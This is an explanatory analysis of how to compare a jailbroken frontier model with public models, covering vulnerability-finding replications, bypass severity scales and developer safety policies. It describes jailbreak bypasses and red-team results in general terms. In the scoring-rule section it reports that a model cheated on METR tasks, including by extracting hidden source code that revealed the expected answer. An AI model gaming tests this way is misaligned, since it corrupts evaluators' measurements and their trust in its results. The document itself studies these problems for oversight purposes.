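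The best-known attempt is by Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight mostly small and cheap models the flawed function on its own, with an explanation of its context. For OpenBSD, he also told the models to consider what happens when certain sequence numbers wrap around, which is close to the cause of the flaw. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully worked out the OpenBSD one.

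The security company Vidoc gave its models somewhat less help. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, its testers chose the right file and had the model divide it into sections. A separate agent then examined each section and could look at other files. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right file and general advice on auditing, but no hint about the flaw and no internet access. The security company Semgrep simply told its models to find vulnerabilities in the right file, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

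| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function, its context and, for OpenBSD, a hint at the cause | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, which the model divided into sections | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | The right file, with general advice | GPT-5.5: 3 of 3; Claude: 1 of 3; Kimi K2: 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 runs |
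| Semgrep | The right file and an instruction to find vulnerabilities | No model | No model |

Vidoc and Semgrep both used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but got opposite results on the FreeBSD flaw. Vidoc's models may have done better because a separate agent focused on each small section. That can't fully explain the difference, because Semgrep's models still mostly failed when the testers pointed them to the right function. A model's failure with one workflow is weak evidence that it lacks the ability to find the flaw.

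David and Gervais also tested four other flaws linked to Mythos. Across all six flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. When the models failed, they had usually settled too early on another plausible fault in the same file. The Claude result is uncertain because David and Gervais call the model Opus 4.7 but list an identifier dated May 2025, which suggests a much older version. An outdated comparison model makes Mythos look more exceptional.

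None of the replications shows that a cheap model could have found these flaws starting from a whole operating system. Fort acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also argues that any well-designed system narrows the search before a model examines the code closely. This is fair, since Anthropic's own process ranked files by how promising they looked and made many attempts in parallel. But narrowing the search is part of the work, so the target and the comparison models need the same starting material and the same chance to narrow it.

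### False alarms

A model that calls all code vulnerable will get a perfect score on a test that contains only flawed code. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six models both the flawed and the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three models raised a false alarm in every run on the repaired code, so their answers did not distinguish the two versions. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs.

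Such a high rate of false alarms would make a wide search nearly useless. Suppose one function in 100 is flawed, and a model catches it but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones. It would report 67 flaws, only one of them real. The rate on ordinary code may be lower, because a repaired function closely resembles the flawed one and Fort's prompts encouraged the models to look for faults. Still, a reader in a forum discussion of the work, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, reasonably took the count as a sign that the models were very poor at telling flawed code from sound code.

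Whether Mythos-class models are special depends partly on how often they raise false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws matter. Galea Curmi and Wilde likewise found that the strongest models had low false-report rates, while some much cheaper models found about as many real flaws. A test that counts only successes would not show this advantage. Neither Vidoc nor David and Gervais measured the false-alarm rate on code without flaws, though David and Gervais recommend adding such code to future tests.

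Fort has since defended his position in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* by pointing to flaws that software maintainers have publicly confirmed, including three in FreeBSD credited to AISLE and three credited to Anthropic in the same release cycle. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, he added that AISLE found six flaws in curl after Mythos had scanned it and found one. This is stronger evidence than the tests with hints, because the maintainers had no reason to accept false reports. But it compares a model with a specialist company's whole system, which an attacker may not be able to get.

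### Flaws the models may already know

A model may recognise a published vulnerability from its training data without being able to find a new one. If the comparison models have memorised the answer, they will seem as good at discovery as a target model that worked it out. The target can also seem better than the comparison models only because its training data is more recent and includes the vulnerability. A model with internet access can simply look up the advisory.

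Recall probably explains little of Fort's results, because most of his models came out before Anthropic disclosed the flaws. It will matter more in repeat tests with newer models. Signs of recall include a model naming the official entry for a flaw, describing code it has not opened, or scoring much lower on flaws published after its training ended. Galea Curmi and Wilde avoided most of the problem by using a codebase whose flaws were not yet public, although the models may have seen the code itself in training.

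Recall sometimes does no harm to a decision about one bypass. If the bypassed model produced only a flaw that is already in a public database, an attacker could have read about it there, so it doesn't matter whether a comparison model recalled the flaw or discovered it. But it is a mistake to conclude from such a test that the comparison models could also find flaws nobody has reported.

### Pooled successes and single steps

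The more models testers try, the more likely at least one will succeed. Suppose eight models each have a 10% chance of completing a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one model succeeds is 57% with one attempt each and 92% with three. Reporting only that "a public model did it" would make the group look better than a target model that succeeds 60% of the time, although every model in the group is far worse.

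A pool's results can differ greatly from those of its members. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software, twice each, and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive combination found 60.4% of these over its two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were each found by only one model. Vidoc's headline claim also relies partly on pooling, because only one of its two models found the OpenBSD flaw.

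A score pooled across several models isn't always unfair, because an attacker with enough money can also run many models. However, the attacker has to pay for the runs and sort through the false alarms. Testers should either name the comparison model in advance or give the target model as many attempts as the whole pool. If different models succeed on different tasks, testers should say so.

Testing only one step of an attack can also hide a model's lead, because small differences at each step compound over a long operation. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps. If models had to complete them in order without retries, one with a 99% chance of success at each step would finish about 72% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would finish about 3% of the time. The gap between them would be nine points on any single step and about 69 points on the full attack.

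The replications mostly tested whether models could find a flaw. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, including how to get around a limit on the size of the attack code. None proposed Mythos's solution. Several suggested plausible alternatives, but nobody ran them. Vidoc did not attempt the full exploit either. This matters because the evidence for Mythos's lead is clearest in writing exploits. If the danger lies in a complete attack, the comparison models have to attempt one in an isolated test environment.

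### When the scoring rule decides the result

Two teams can report different results from the same transcripts because they disagree about what counts as a success. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

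METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The choice also changes Sol's ranking. When cheating counts as failure, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

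Deciding how to score a shortcut is harder in a hacking test, because breaking rules is part of the skill. Testers can ask whether the shortcut would exist outside the test. A model that finds an unplanned weakness in the target computer has shown an ability that an attacker could use, but reading the grader's answer file shows only that the test was insecure.

Partial credit causes smaller disagreements. One of Fort's models got most of the way to the OpenBSD flaw, so the test had either one or two successes in eight, depending on the scoring rule. In David and Gervais's test, GPT-5.5 found two of the six assigned flaws, or three if the count includes one it reported while working on a different task. Testers should set the scoring rule beforehand and read the transcripts of surprising successes. If the conclusion depends on the rule, they should publish the result under each reasonable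 one.

### Testers with an interest in the result

Most organisations able to run these comparisons stand to gain from a particular result. A developer facing a restriction wants other models to do as well as its own, so it has little reason to look for errors that hide its model's lead. It may want the opposite result when it launches the model. Anthropic called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, while arguing that a bypass of its twin, Fable 5, had exposed nothing special. Both statements can be true, but each suited the company's needs at the time. Anthropic had already said publicly that the capability was not unique by the time it published its comparison, as VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes. A tester who has already announced a conclusion may stop looking for errors once the results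 agree with it.

AISLE and Vidoc have their own commercial interest in the comparison, because both sell products that look more valuable if Anthropic's restricted model is not essential. Vidoc promotes its product in the same post as its results. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier repeated AISLE's result without mentioning the isolated code or the hint. The LessWrong essay says that Schneier is apparently an adviser to AISLE.

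Developers also have some freedom in the scores they report for rivals' models. According to a Fortune investigation described by TNW, OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after the launch. It changed the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. Some changes helped Anthropic, and OpenAI said that evaluations normally vary by a few points. OpenAI also recommends that outsiders compare models using the settings it uses in its own products. This makes sense for predicting what customers will experience, but those settings also raised OpenAI's score.

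A government that has already restricted a model has a reason to prefer tests that make the model stand out, such as those that give the other models a poor harness. An agency that hopes to use the model may prefer tests that show little difference between the models. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the Fable 5 directive, so a comparison by its researchers would need the same scrutiny as one by Anthropic.

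Even an outside tester may depend on the developer. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

None of this proves a result wrong. Fort had a commercial interest, but he published his transcripts, and when a critic challenged him, he ran the test that revealed the false alarms. A comparison that decides whether millions of people keep access to a model should not depend on the tester's willingness to do this. The two sides could agree in advance on the tasks, hints, budgets and scoring rule, and each could then prepare the model whose success would help its case. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic would have prepared the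 comparison models, and Amazon or the government would have prepared Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed. Someone with no stake in the outcome could have graded the answers.

### How the Fable 5 comparison stands up

Anthropic's published description rules out several of these errors for the exploit demonstration. All eight named models reproduced it, so refusals or poor elicitation can't have made Fable 5 falsely appear ahead, and Anthropic did not have to pick one lucky success from a large group. Refusals or a poor harness may have kept some of the models from finding the vulnerabilities, but that would make Fable 5 look more exceptional and weaken Anthropic's own case.

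Most of the errors that could hide a lead have not been ruled out. Haiku 4.5 succeeded at the exploit task, which suggests that the task was too easy to separate the models. Anthropic did not say whether it told the other models where the flaws were. On 12 June it had described the flaws as already known, so the models may have seen them in training. It gave no false-alarm rates, although a Mythos-class model might be expected to do better on that measure. It also reported no test of a complete attack.

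These gaps mostly affect Anthropic's broader claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Publishing the prompts and running the same models on repaired copies of the code would have closed two of them with little extra work.

| Error | Effect on the target's apparent lead | Sign in the data | Correction | Fable 5 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting refusal as inability | Exaggerates it | Failures cluster on sensitive subjects | Record refusals separately; retest with fewer safeguards | Ruled out for the exploit |
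| Less elicitation for comparison models | Exaggerates it | Scores jump when the harness changes | Use a common harness and each model's best one | Ruled out for the exploit |
| Tasks that are too easy | Hides it | A much weaker model also passes | Add harder versions | Open, and likely |
| Telling comparison models where to look | Hides it | Success disappears without the hint | Give all models the same material | Open |
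| Ignoring false alarms | Hides it if the target raises fewer | Models also flag repaired code | Include sound code in the test | Open |
| Flaws already published | Usually hides it | Scores fall on new flaws | Use unpublished flaws; block internet access | Open |
| Counting any success in a group | Hides it | A different model succeeds on each task | Name the comparison model first, or equalise total attempts | Ruled out for the exploit; open for finding flaws |
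| Testing a single step | Hides it | Models are close on steps but far apart on whole attacks | Test the complete operation | Open |
| Choice of scoring rule | Either | The ranking changes with the rule | Fix the rule first; report alternatives | Open |
| Tester's own interest | Moves it in the tester's favour | Most judgement calls favour one side | Publish transcripts; let opposing sides prepare the models | Open |

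## Rating the severity of a bypass

A comparison of models might show that a bypass lets attackers score five percentage points higher on a set of tasks than they could with the best public model. An official then has to consider that gain along with other facts, such as how many kinds of attack the technique works for and how soon somebody else will find it. In June 2026 there was no agreed scale for doing this, and the two sides argued with words such as "narrow" and "minor".

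Knowing that a bypass exists does not help in deciding whether to restrict access to a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a peer-reviewed proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof does not show that the prompts that get through are easy to find or useful to an attacker. But if every model has a bypass, only the severity of the bypass can justify treating one model differently from another.

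### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it worked on with its Glasswing partners. The company wants developers and governments to describe bypasses in the same terms. The scale has five levels: none (CJS-0, also called "informational"), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If each were four times as serious, for example, a critical bypass would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

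Assessors score a bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability only | Many different targets or methods of attack |
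| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both relate to the attacker's skill. Capability gain measures how much hacking skill the bypass gives the attacker, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A bypass that takes a prompting specialist a week to operate but produces exploits that otherwise only a top security researcher could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A one-line prompt that yields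 a beginner's network scan would have the opposite scores. False alarms reduce capability gain. If the model reports 50 flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still needs expert judgement.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One output is severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
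- The developer has no way to repair the safeguard soon.
- The bypass combines with other unrepaired ones into something materially worse.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool built into many Java programs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. In the example, a bypassed model finds this flaw. In two versions, the year is 2021 and no other tool can find Log4Shell, so the bypass rates as severe. In another version, the model finds the flaw today, when every scanner detects it, so the capability gain and the severity level are both zero.

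That zero applies to the bypass, not the flaw. Log4Shell was probably more dangerous to an unpatched server after it became public, because any attacker could look it up. For the same reason, a bypassed model would have given attackers very little extra help.

Every rating therefore needs a date. The rule against lowering a level does not seem to conflict with this, since it limits the assessors' discretion within one assessment, and a later assessment would start from new scores. However, a developer that is slow to assess a report may get a milder rating than it deserves, because another model may catch up in the meantime. Assessors could prevent this by scoring the bypass as of the day the report arrived and adding a separate current score if the two differ.

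Log4Shell also shows why the assessors need to be able to raise a bypass's severity level. A bypass that exposed only Log4Shell in 2021 would have scored zero for breadth because it worked on a single vulnerability, although few flaws of that decade did more damage. Anthropic's exception for a single severe output closely fits this case.

### How the draft would treat Amazon's finding

If Anthropic was right that other public models could do everything Amazon got Fable 5 to do, the capability gain was zero and the Amazon bypass would rate as CJS-0. But if the other models needed many more attempts than Fable 5 to produce the exploit demonstration, an assessor might give one point for capability gain, and the other three criteria would then affect the rating. Those would not score low, because the researchers only had to reword an ordinary request about code, they found the technique within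 days of the launch, and it exposed several vulnerabilities.

The choice between zero and one for capability gain can therefore matter more than any other judgement in the assessment, yet it is often the one assessors have the least evidence for. A test with 20 runs per model can easily fail to distinguish no gain from a serious gain. When the evidence is that weak, calculating the level with both values and publishing the range would be more honest.

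The scale would also have settled less of the June dispute than one might hope. An official who believes that any bypass of a Mythos-class model is dangerous, whatever other models can do, disagrees with the stop at zero. That official could try to raise the level using the provision for cases where the calculation underestimates the real risk. The draft does not clearly rule this out, because Anthropic explicitly describes its list of reasons as incomplete. Two assessors who agree on all four scores could therefore still end up several levels apart.

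### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a framework with much the same four criteria. Breadth became "capability scope", ease of weaponization became "ease of deployment" and discoverability became "ease of discovery". *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that assessors score each criterion from 0 to 3 and group the criteria into severity and likelihood, and that the score for capability gain limits the total. In the July draft, the top score for capability gain was 4.

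The grouping formalizes a division Anthropic had already described. Capability gain and breadth concern what an attacker gets from the bypass, and the other two concern how quickly it could become a real problem.

The limit is probably the most important change. In Anthropic's draft, only a zero for capability gain stops the rating, so high scores on other factors can still raise the rating of a bypass with a tiny gain. Under the Forum's rule, a technique that is widely known and very easy to use but gives attackers only slightly more capability than they already had should stay near the bottom of the scale. An assessor's choice between zero and one for capability gain also matters less, because either score now keeps the rating low.

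The definition of capability gain may be ambiguous. Business Standard's *Explained* paraphrases the criterion in version 1.0 as the "new or restricted" capability that the bypass unlocks, but a restricted capability is not always new. Exploit writing is restricted on Fable 5, because Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block it, but it is not new to an attacker who can get the same exploit from GPT-5.5. If "restricted" is enough, Amazon's finding scores above zero whatever other models can do. The newspaper's summary may well be looser than the rule itself, but assessors who read the criterion in these two ways would disagree about the score that limits all the others.

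The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treated the choice of baseline as unsettled and suggested that shared industry practices might help to resolve it. A common scoring sheet is a step in that direction only if companies also agree on which tools and models count as existing help.

Business Standard reports that the Forum regards version 1.0 as an initial release, plans to test it against different bypasses, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It would be premature for a government to restrict access based on a version 1.0 score alone.

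### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting bypasses, has a scale that relies on counting rather than judgement. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, the score out of 10 is

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3Q),

where V is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, M is the share of tested models, S is the share of tested subjects and Q is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. If the technique cannot be adapted to other subjects at all, S is zero. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80%. The vendors contribute 1.5 points, the models 1.05, the subjects 2 and the quality 2.4, for a score of 6.95.

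If the same technique affected only one vendor and one model, V would be 0.2 and M would be 0.1, and the score would fall to 5.05.

0DIN measures quality with five standard tests. Four check whether an answer contains the specific details that working instructions for an illegal drug, a nerve agent or anthrax would need. The fifth measures how much of the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book the model reproduces word for word. The threshold for a bounty is 70% on the weapon and drug tests and 80% on the copyright test. A technique must also work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Cohere's Command R, because 0DIN found that those models break their own rules too easily.

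Most of this scoring is easier to repeat than a judgement about capability gain, because two testers who use the same models, subjects and quality tests should get similar scores. But the formula doesn't account for whether the attacker could have got the material elsewhere. A perfect copy of the Harry Potter book gets the maximum quality score, even though reproducing it gives nobody a new capability, since anyone can borrow the book from a library.

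### When a bypass works on other models, and when other models don't need one

A bypass is more dangerous if the same technique gets past the safeguards on other models, because one discovery can then be used against many products. It is less dangerous if other models already provide the same capability in normal use, because the bypass adds nothing. People sometimes defend a bypassed model by saying that "other models do it too", which can mean either, and a rater who confuses the two can adjust the severity rating in the wrong direction.

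| New finding | CJS draft | 0DIN's formula |
|---|---|---|
| The technique works on another company's model | No direct effect, since breadth counts tasks and targets | Rises by at least 0.5 if 0DIN tests five vendors |
| Other models already provide the capability without a bypass | Falls, to CJS-0 if they match it fully | No effect |
| The technique works on more kinds of harmful task | Usually rises | Rises if the tasks belong to a new subject |
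| Much of the output is wrong | Falls | Falls |

The 0DIN scale and the draft CJS scale can rate the same technique very differently, as two invented cases show. The first technique works on all the vendors, models and subjects tested and gives perfect answers, but any search engine would give the same answers. It scores 10 on the 0DIN scale and zero on the CJS scale. The second works on one model in ten, from one vendor in five, and on only one subject, but that model is the only one in the world that can attack a well-defended network from start to finish. With perfect output, this technique scores 3.65 on the 0DIN scale but would get the top mark for capability gain on the CJS scale.

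0DIN's formula is still useful for ranking techniques, which helps anyone who pays for them or has to decide how many developers to warn. But an official deciding whether to withdraw one model mainly needs to know what attackers would lose, and that depends more on how widely the capability is available. Anthropic's June 2026 comparison addressed that availability, but it did not show whether Amazon's rewording would also have defeated other companies' safeguards.

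A bypass that works across many kinds of request on one product may still fail on that product's closest competitors, even if all of them could do the forbidden work. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release about FAR.AI's July test of four leading models, reports 448 distinct universal bypasses of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro across all the test's searches. The same searches found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

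FAR.AI's method might also help assessors measure discoverability, which they otherwise have to estimate. A random search finds a bypass for Grok 4.5 for $58 on average, and a bypass that easy to find is close to what Anthropic means by one that might as well be public. Assessors who use the same tools could check each other's figures, which is harder with an estimate such as "months of specialist work".

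### Adding scores that measure different things

The scores on Anthropic's four criteria are ordinal, meaning they rank findings but don't measure how far apart they are. Going from 1 to 2 on discoverability may not change the danger as much as going from 1 to 2 on capability gain, but adding the scores counts both steps equally.

Suppose one bypass scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three criteria, and another scores 4 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both add up to 10, but the first barely improves on the tools attackers already have, while the second gives them expert-level help with severe consequences.

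The draft's adding of scores is partly defensible, because Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. Adding would be correct if every step on every criterion multiplied the danger by the same factor. But if a step in capability gain multiplied the danger by ten and a step on any other criterion only doubled it, the danger of the first bypass would be 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 and that of the second 10⁴ × 2⁶ = 640,000. The second would be 125 times as dangerous, even though both have the same total score.

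The logarithmic reading also explains why the draft needs a separate rule for zero. Multiplying by zero makes the whole result zero, but when assessors add scores, a zero leaves the others unchanged. By stopping when the capability gain is zero, assessors get the same result as multiplication in the case where it matters most. The Forum's limit extends the same idea to low scores above zero.

0DIN's formula has no such rule. If a technique made every model answer on every subject but the answers were worthless, it would still score 7.0, slightly more than the 6.95 in 0DIN's own example. The bounty thresholds should exclude that extreme case, since the answers would fail the quality tests, but milder versions can pass. Also, because the quality score is an average, a technique that produces flawless instructions for one weapon but poor answers on two other subjects gets only a middling one.

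Better numbers would require evidence about which bypasses led to harm, and there are few public cases. Until there are more, publishing the four scores beside the final level would let readers distinguish between bypasses that have the same total but different scores.

### Lessons from rating software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has been the security industry's shared standard for nearly two decades. The newsletter Resilient Cyber considers the four criteria a reasonable start but warns that security teams misused CVSS for years. They used its score to decide what to repair first, although the score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory and doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach it. The newsletter cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity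 alone was no better than choosing at random.

Two later systems were designed to fill these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 pieces of information about it. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations can use EPSS to cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. But EPSS does not account for how much the affected system matters to its owner. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a single score with a decision tree that leads from a few questions to a course of action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has adopted SSVC for federal agencies in place of deadlines based on CVSS, although the data it needs are still incomplete.

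None of the four criteria for AI bypasses covers whether anyone has already used the technique to do harm. Discoverability affects only how likely this is. The developer of a closed model could easily add the result of a log search to every rating, with a note on how far back the logs go. Predicting future use, as EPSS does, would be much harder because it would take many past cases, which developers would have to pool.

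Resilient Cyber also objects that the criteria leave out where the model is deployed. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent with access to a company's production systems. According to Business Standard, Microsoft similarly judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique.

This objection is strong when an outsider hijacks somebody else's AI system, but weaker in the cases the CJS draft mainly addresses, where the attacker is the model's user and can connect it to whatever tools the attack requires. When deciding whether the public should have access to a model, assessors can reasonably assume a capable attacker with good tools. A bank that runs the model inside its own network needs a separate assessment, but Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip it, just as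 most never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

A decision tree might suit bypasses better than a sum, since it would avoid adding scores that measure different things and could start with capability gain. Someone would still have to judge whether a bypass gives attackers anything new.

### Developers as judges of their own models

The developer usually rates the severity of a bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act. A researcher without FAR.AI's contacts presumably has less influence.

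The rule that assessors may not lower a calculated level prevents a company from calculating a "high" rating and then changing it to "low". But the company can still get a "low" rating by giving low scores in the first place, and a single zero for capability gain ends the assessment. Capability gain is also the criterion that outsiders are least able to check, because a full comparison may need a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

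A published scoring sheet still makes a biased rating easier to challenge. The finder can score the bypass separately, and if both scores are public, readers can see which criterion the two sides disagree on. Had Anthropic and the government both published scores in June 2026, they would probably have differed on capability gain, which would have drawn attention to the comparison of models while the decision was still open.

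Resilient Cyber accepts that the leading developers were a sensible group to start the work, but doubts that many people will trust a scale controlled by the companies it rates. Moving the scale from Anthropic to the Forum does not solve this, since the Forum's members are those same companies. The newsletter would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, which is developing a wider AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8. AIVSS also covers faults such as poisoned training data, and its founding members include people from government agencies and banks as well as from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The newsletter's author discloses that he is also a founding member. He therefore has an interest in AIVSS, but the conflict of interest he describes exists regardless. A neutral body would still need access to the developers' models to do much more than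 check their calculations.

### Risks other than cyberattacks

Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework cover only cyber risks. 0DIN's framework mostly covers other subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright among them, and none of the framework's five standard tests involves a cyberattack.

Starting with cyber risks was sensible, because testers can run an exploit to see whether it works. They cannot make a pathogen to check a model's instructions, so a score for capability gain in biology would depend much more on expert opinion and tests of harmless steps.

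The reasoning behind the Log4Shell example also applies poorly to chemical weapons. Defenders can repair a software flaw once it becomes public, which makes a bypass that reveals only what everybody knows somewhat less worrying. They have no equivalent repair once instructions for a nerve agent are public. A bypass that repeated those instructions would still have a capability gain of zero if attackers could find them just as easily elsewhere, but assessors would have to be far more certain that attackers could do so before they stopped scoring. The chemical-weapon bypass that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI falls outside both the July draft and version 1.0.

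## What company policies and laws say about restricting access

Only a developer's own safety policy or a law can oblige it to restrict a model, however severe a bypass is rated. The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise at most a review of safeguards after a bypass. Neither the US executive order of June 2026 nor California's law on advanced AI requires them to do more. Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice, however, have agreed to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks become unacceptable, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand this.

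### What the developers have promised

Under all three policies, the company tests whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If it has, the company must add safeguards. The policies contain much less about safeguards that fail after release.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. It has no threshold for people who use a model to carry out cyberattacks, so it does not cover a bypass like Amazon's. For biology, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, bug bounties and other protections against bypasses. It expects these protections to remain hard to circumvent but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. It does not commit to any particular action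 on a released model if somebody gets past them.

The policy's reporting rules do not require a quick response either. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover noteworthy changes to its safeguards. Anthropic must also provide an analysis between reports when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but not when a safeguard fails. Under this policy alone, the public might wait six months for an account of a serious bypass.

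Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer policy, which committed it to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said, under "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", that Anthropic would replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it could neither meet the required standard nor control the risk with interim measures. Anthropic wrote this mainly for models that had become too capable for their safeguards, but it could also have applied to a serious bypass.

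Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delays only for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Even then, it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

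That reasoning is more convincing for a long pause in development than for a short restriction on one released model. A company that takes a model offline for two weeks can continue its research and will probably not fall far behind, although it may lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards.

If the argument that other models are just as dangerous plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. This rule applies only to risk reports, so Anthropic's executives could make the same argument about a newly found bypass without asking either body.

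OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest trigger. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group normally makes this judgment and can recommend further tests, stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions. The group tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which the board can reverse. Urgent cases can go through a fast track.

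OpenAI sets no deadline for the review and doesn't say how badly a safeguard must fail before access has to be restricted. The framework also covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few cyber bypasses would lead to harm near that scale.

OpenAI's strictest rule applies when a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, at which it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might be at that level. OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing a new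 version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept a serious delay, but holding back an unreleased model is easier than withdrawing one that customers rely on.

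Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least specific about what happens after release. The company's risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated" in response to what it learns from monitoring, including about incidents. An internal body reviews any material change to the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments, but it does not promise to restrict access in the meantime.

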